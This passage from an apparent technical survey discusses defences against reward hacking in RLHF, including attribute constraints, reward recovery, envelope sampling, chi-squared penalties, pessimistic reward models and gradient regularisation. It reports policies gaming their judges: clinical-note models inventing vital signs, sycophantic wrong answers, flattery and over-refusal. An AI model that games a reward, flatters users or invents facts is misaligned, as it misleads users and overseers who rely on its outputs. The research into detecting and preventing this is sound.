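$$\Delta u\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,r)}{\beta}$$

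If the listed attributes explain a share R² of u's variance, constraining them reduces the largest possible drift in u to √(1 − R²) times its unconstrained value. The drift can still reach 32% of that value when the listed attributes explain 90% of the variance, and 10% when they explain 99%.

Broad scores often explain much less than that. If an honesty score is the average of ten independent components with equal variance, it explains only 10% of the variance in each. If candour is one of those components, holding the score fixed still allows up to 95% of the maximum drift in candour. Training could make answers less candid but more accurate without changing the average. If every pair of components has a correlation of 0.8, the score explains 82% of the variance in each, and the limit falls to 42%. Constraining a broad attribute protects its components well only if they tend to rise and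 fall together.

There is some evidence that constraints also protect attributes nobody listed. Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow change in training can shift many behaviours at once, so a constraint on a general quality might protect many of them. Honesty steering supports this idea, although it left many answers misaligned.

Training on a single broad measure of quality gives worse results. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) evaluated the toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, truthfulness and privacy of models trained on general human preferences. Preference training didn't reliably improve these attributes and often made them worse. The experiment doesn't directly test broad constraints, because the general preference was the main reward and honesty and harmlessness had no separate thresholds.

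The name of a broad attribute can also cover behaviour that developers want to prevent. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and acknowledged that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. A rater asked whether an answer is supportive may give a flattering answer a high score, so a minimum score for supportiveness could increase flattery.

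Broad questions are also harder to answer consistently. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they judged overall preference. Splitting a broad attribute into several scores can make the labels more reliable and stop a gain in one component from hiding a loss in another, but the developer must name those components.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to check how well a set of measures covers what developers care about. Developers would test the model on measures that training did not use, as well as on new examples of the measures it did use. To test a constraint on honesty, for example, they could leave candour, sycophancy and stated confidence out of the honesty score, train the policy, and measure all three. If candour fell while the honesty score stayed above its threshold, candour would need its own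 constraint.

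## Finding unlisted attributes and protecting without a list

A developer will set a threshold for candour only if they already suspect that training might reduce it. Some methods help developers find attributes that belong on the list of those to protect. Others need no list, and either restrict how far training can move the policy or make the main reward harder to exploit.

### Screening candidates before training

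The covariance rule lets a developer check an attribute before training. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and has a person or a language model mark which ones have the attribute. If those responses score higher than others to the same prompt, training will probably make the attribute more common.

This check needs more responses when the attribute is rarer. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the attribute adds 0.5. If 20% of responses have it, 100 responses are enough for the expected gap to equal two standard errors. If one response in 1,000 has it, the developer needs about 16,000. Screening many candidates also produces false alarms. With 200 attributes unrelated to the reward, about nine would show a gap of at least two standard errors by chance, so a developer should retest any that show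 one on new responses.

An attribute can pass the screen and still get worse, as accuracy on MATH-500 did in Lu and Jiang's experiments. Screening also tests only the candidate attributes someone supplies.

Preference data can reveal some unlisted attributes. Without specifying the attribute in advance, Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find that raters in one data set preferred answers that left out criticism. A developer reading this could add candour to the list. But someone still has to recognise that an optimistic tone can hide a loss of candour, and the method can't find an attribute that never differs between the two answers in a pair.

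### Recovering the reward from the trained policy

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unwanted attributes in what the policy learned. The method needs responses from the policy before and after RLHF, but not the reward model. As in DPO, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response determines that response's reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

To estimate this ratio, they train a separate network R to tell the two models' responses apart. For each prompt, it scores one response y⁺ from the trained model and four responses y₁ to y₄ from the original, and the loss is

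$$-\log\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

A network that minimises this loss gives high scores to the kinds of response that training made more common.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original rewards. When they trained new policies on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' 46 to 49% of the time, close to an even split.

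The recovered reward still misses some of what changed. In one comparison, a policy trained on it gained 94% as much true reward as the original RLHF model. But its KL divergence from that model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the untrained model, so training had removed only about half the divergence. Some of the remainder may be noise, since DPO on the same responses also left a divergence of 0.018, and some could be drift in attributes that the reward doesn't measure.

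Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into features that people can read by training a sparse autoencoder on the network's last hidden layer. The final score is a linear function of that layer, so it is approximately a sum of the features' contributions. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on examples of a known failure and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. GPT-4o then describes each flagged feature from the text that activates it most.

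For a model that wrote overlong answers, this produced 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, repeated points, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too often, it produced 19 features, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The total contribution of the flagged features separated bad responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. The original reward and simple rules, such as checking length, scored 0.58 to 0.79.

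Beigi and colleagues' method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of a failure before it can flag the features of that failure, and they acknowledge that this requires some idea of what the failure looks like. The method is therefore better at turning a vague complaint, such as "the answers are too long", into specific attributes than at finding a problem nobody has noticed.

A developer can then constrain the features the method flags. Beigi and colleagues trained the over-refusing model further on the rest of the recovered reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to limit the flagged features' contribution. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.8%, while appropriate refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 89.8% to 90.9%. With a KL penalty instead, the model refused 18.2% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the flagged features with a fixed weight worked about as well as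 the constraint, so most of the benefit came from identifying the features.

Constraining discovered attributes can have side effects too. Five of the 22 features for overlong answers were unnecessary caveats. Suppressing them might also remove honest expressions of doubt, much as a length penalty made another model overconfident. The test measured the answers' length and quality, which might not reveal this.

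### Demonstrations and before-and-after comparisons

People sometimes follow a rule that they have never written down, and their answers can reveal it. Suppose experts' answers follow the tilted distribution for r − λc, where c is an unknown cost. A developer who knows r and β can estimate the cost from

$$\lambda c(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{expert}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}(x)$$

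For example, the reward might be 0.5 higher for flattering answers, while the experts flatter users only as often as the reference policy does. The logarithm is then the same for flattering and other answers, so the experts behave as if flattery carried a penalty of 0.5.

This works only if the demonstrations include situations where the reward and the hidden rule conflict. If no user asks about a flawed plan, the experts' answers contain no evidence about candour. The calculation also can't distinguish a principle from a habit, so experts who write short answers because they are busy will appear to be following a limit on length.

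Developers can also give the model the same prompts before and after training and ask people, or another language model, to describe the differences. Nobody has to name an attribute first, but the prompts determine which differences appear. Suppose one prompt in 100 invites flattery, and training raises the flattery rate on those prompts from 20% to 97%. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the number of flattering answers would rise from about 2 to 10, which is easy to overlook. With 100 prompts about flawed plans, it would rise from 20 to 97, but somebody would have to think of those prompts. IR3 has the same problem because its network learns only from the prompts it receives.

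### Labelling the responses that training will favour

A judge's errors can stay hidden because the reference policy rarely produces the responses that the judge overrates. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) choose responses for experts to label before the main training run, aiming to include those that training would make common.

Suppose the developer draws responses from a distribution q, has experts label them, and uses the labels to revise the judge. Let h be the experts' score and r̂ the revised judge's. With β as the KL coefficient, the final policy's loss compared with training on h directly is at most

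$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,C(q)\,\mathrm{Var}_q(h-\hat r)$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining errors. C(q) is the largest factor by which training might make any response more common than it is under q. If q gives a response once in a million samples and the trained policy might give it once in ten, C(q) is at least 100,000.

Envelope sampling uses the q that minimizes the worst case of C(q). In practice, the developer first trains a policy against the original judge and samples from it, keeping a larger share of its less likely responses. The theory assumes that the experts' score and the revised judge are both close to the original judge, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say usually can't be checked.

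They tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored completeness and gave credit for recording vital signs, so a policy could raise its score by inventing them. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the experts, and a second model rewrote the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, as scored by GPT-5.6 Terra |
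|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Choosing better notes to label prevented most of the damage, although the final quality was only slightly above the starting level. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Terra to flag invented findings, so the fabrication was not discovered without guidance. Envelope sampling can show an expert a strange response, but the expert has to notice what is wrong with it.

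A second experiment shows why the choice of samples matters. A model answered 58 trivia questions by choosing between the correct answer and a wrong one that the user had suggested. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers then used a judge that rewarded agreement and calculated that the ideal policy trained against it would choose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time.

After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all the labels were on correct answers. With 256 labels on envelope samples, half of them on wrong answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 envelope samples or more than 14,000 ordinary ones. The correct labels were already known, so the experiment tests how well the method finds a judge's errors, not whether experts would recognise them.

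### Penalising rare responses more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of specifying constraints. They propose a stronger general penalty based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

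χ² uses the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. The table compares the two divergences for changes from earlier examples.

| Change | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery rises from 20% to 97% | 1.45 | 3.7 |
| A harmful attribute rises from 0.1% to 13% | 0.51 | About 17 |
| An extreme-scoring response rises from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 | 0.01 | About 100 |

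The last row is the case in which catastrophic Goodhart defeats the KL penalty. A χ² penalty would make the same change very costly.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about true quality. Let ρ be the correlation between the measured and true rewards on the reference policy's responses. Measuring each gain in standard deviations on those responses gives

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

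With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the measured gain is below 0.6, the formula doesn't guarantee improvement.

To use the bound, the developer has to know ρ, which requires some evidence about true quality. The bound also applies only to overall true quality, so candour could still fall if accuracy improved enough to compensate. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a similar bound for each attribute separately, even if nobody has named it. The attribute's average can't move by more than √χ² times its standard deviation. At χ² = 1, an attribute found in 20% of responses could still rise to 60%.

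In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one for training. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL. The difference is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that χ² works better for chatbots.

For agents that take many steps, it matters more to change what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation (its occupancy measure). In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the individual choices but moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

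The reward for this task emphasised the cost of insulin over patients' health. On the true measure of health (higher is better), the original policy scored −72,600 and training without a penalty scored −599,000. An ordinary KL penalty scored −73,400, while penalties on the occupancy of situations and actions scored −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with χ². Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing occupancy rather than from replacing KL with χ². For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing occupancy is equivalent to the ordinary comparison of actions.

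### Making the reward harder to exploit

Dai, Chen and colleagues keep the policy close to the kinds of text on which the reward model was trained, even if the policy moves far from its starting point. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. When the policy chooses a token that those data don't support, training assigns it the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their usual values.

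With three sizes of reward model, this approach reached a higher gold score than PPO with a KL penalty, constrained PPO and two kinds of reward ensemble. It also avoided overoptimisation at KL distances where the KL penalty failed to prevent it. Constrained PPO limited only the main reward, so the comparison doesn't show how a threshold on a separate attribute would have performed.

Pessimistic reward models handle uncertainty by lowering the scores of responses that the policy might exploit. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly fine-tune it against best-of-64 sampling. At each step, they take the response that the current reward model scores highest and lower its score relative to a reference response. A second term in the loss keeps the model accurate on the original human preferences, which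 stops it from lowering scores indiscriminately.

Gradient regularisation changes how the policy learns instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploited errors often lie at sharp peaks, where a slightly different response would score much lower. They therefore favour flatter regions by penalising the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters φ:

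$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[r]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[r]\big\|^2$$

Estimating the penalty takes a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

Each row of the table comes from a different experiment, so only figures within a row are comparable.

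| Method | Measure of quality | Before RL | No safeguard | KL penalty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | Larger model's reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Pessimistic reward, no KL | Win rate against human summaries | 25.6% | 7.2% | 40.2% | 40.8% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL | Win rate against reference answers, 3-billion-parameter model | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

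Gradient regularisation has the clearest advantage over the KL penalty, though GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. It also helped when a small language model judged answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Without a safeguard, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it exploited the judge. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

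The policy trained with the pessimistic reward won about as often as the one trained with the KL penalty, but it ended 114 nats from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 for the KL-penalized policy. This is good evidence that a policy can move far without losing overall quality. It also means the first policy had much more room to change in ways that a judge comparing summaries would not notice.

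Other general safeguards have related limits. In Dai, Chen and colleagues' tests, ensembles of four reward models still allowed overoptimisation. Mixing pretraining text into the updates discourages changes that make ordinary text less likely, but it protects only behaviour that the model uses when predicting that text.

### When raters reward the unlisted attribute

Making the reward model more accurate doesn't remove a preference that raters really have. If raters prefer flattery by 0.5, an accurate reward model will reward it by 0.5. Restricting the policy to text covered by the preference data doesn't exclude flattery, because that data contains flattering answers. A pessimistic reward model still has to fit the raters' choices, and the models in an ensemble trained on those choices will give flattery similar rewards.

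Gradient regularisation has the same weakness if the preference is smooth. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this in their experiments. A steady bonus for agreeable answers could create such a region.

KL and χ² penalties limit this kind of drift, but they also limit the improvements that the developer wants. The next table extends the flattery example, using the ideal policy under each method. Flattery adds 0.5 to the reward, overconfidence adds 0.2, and a desirable quality adds 1. Each initially appears in 20% of answers, independently of the others. The developer has listed only flattery.

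| Method | Flattery | Overconfidence (unlisted) | Desirable quality | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 97% | 65% | Nearly 100% | 1.28 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.74 | 25% | 22% | 31% | 0.14 |
| χ² penalty that gives the same flattery rate | 25% | 22% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Flattery limited to 25%, β = 0.1 | 25% | 65% | Nearly 100% | 0.91 |
| Flattery limited to 25%, β = 0.5 | 25% | 27% | 65% | 0.49 |

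The χ² penalty has no advantage over KL here because all three attributes are common. Either penalty can almost stop overconfidence from rising, but only by giving up about nine-tenths of the gain in reward. The constraint on flattery keeps much more of that gain but doesn't limit the rise in overconfidence. If flattery and overconfidence were correlated, the constraint could raise or lower overconfidence, as the partial-covariance formula predicts.

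The last row combines a constraint with a moderate KL penalty. The constraint counters the strong incentive that the developer knows about, so the penalty only has to limit the weaker one. Overconfidence rises by 7 percentage points instead of 45, but the reward gain is about half of what the constraint alone would allow. An unlisted attribute with a strong incentive would still rise a lot. For example, overconfidence would reach 40% if it also added 0.5 to the reward.

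Safe RLHF and many later constrained methods already combine thresholds with a KL penalty. Dai, Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, extending their support-based method to several reward models. Testing such a combination properly would require measuring attributes that neither the rewards nor the thresholds cover. A model could become less candid and still get a higher gold score or win rate if the gold model or judge also rates praise higher.
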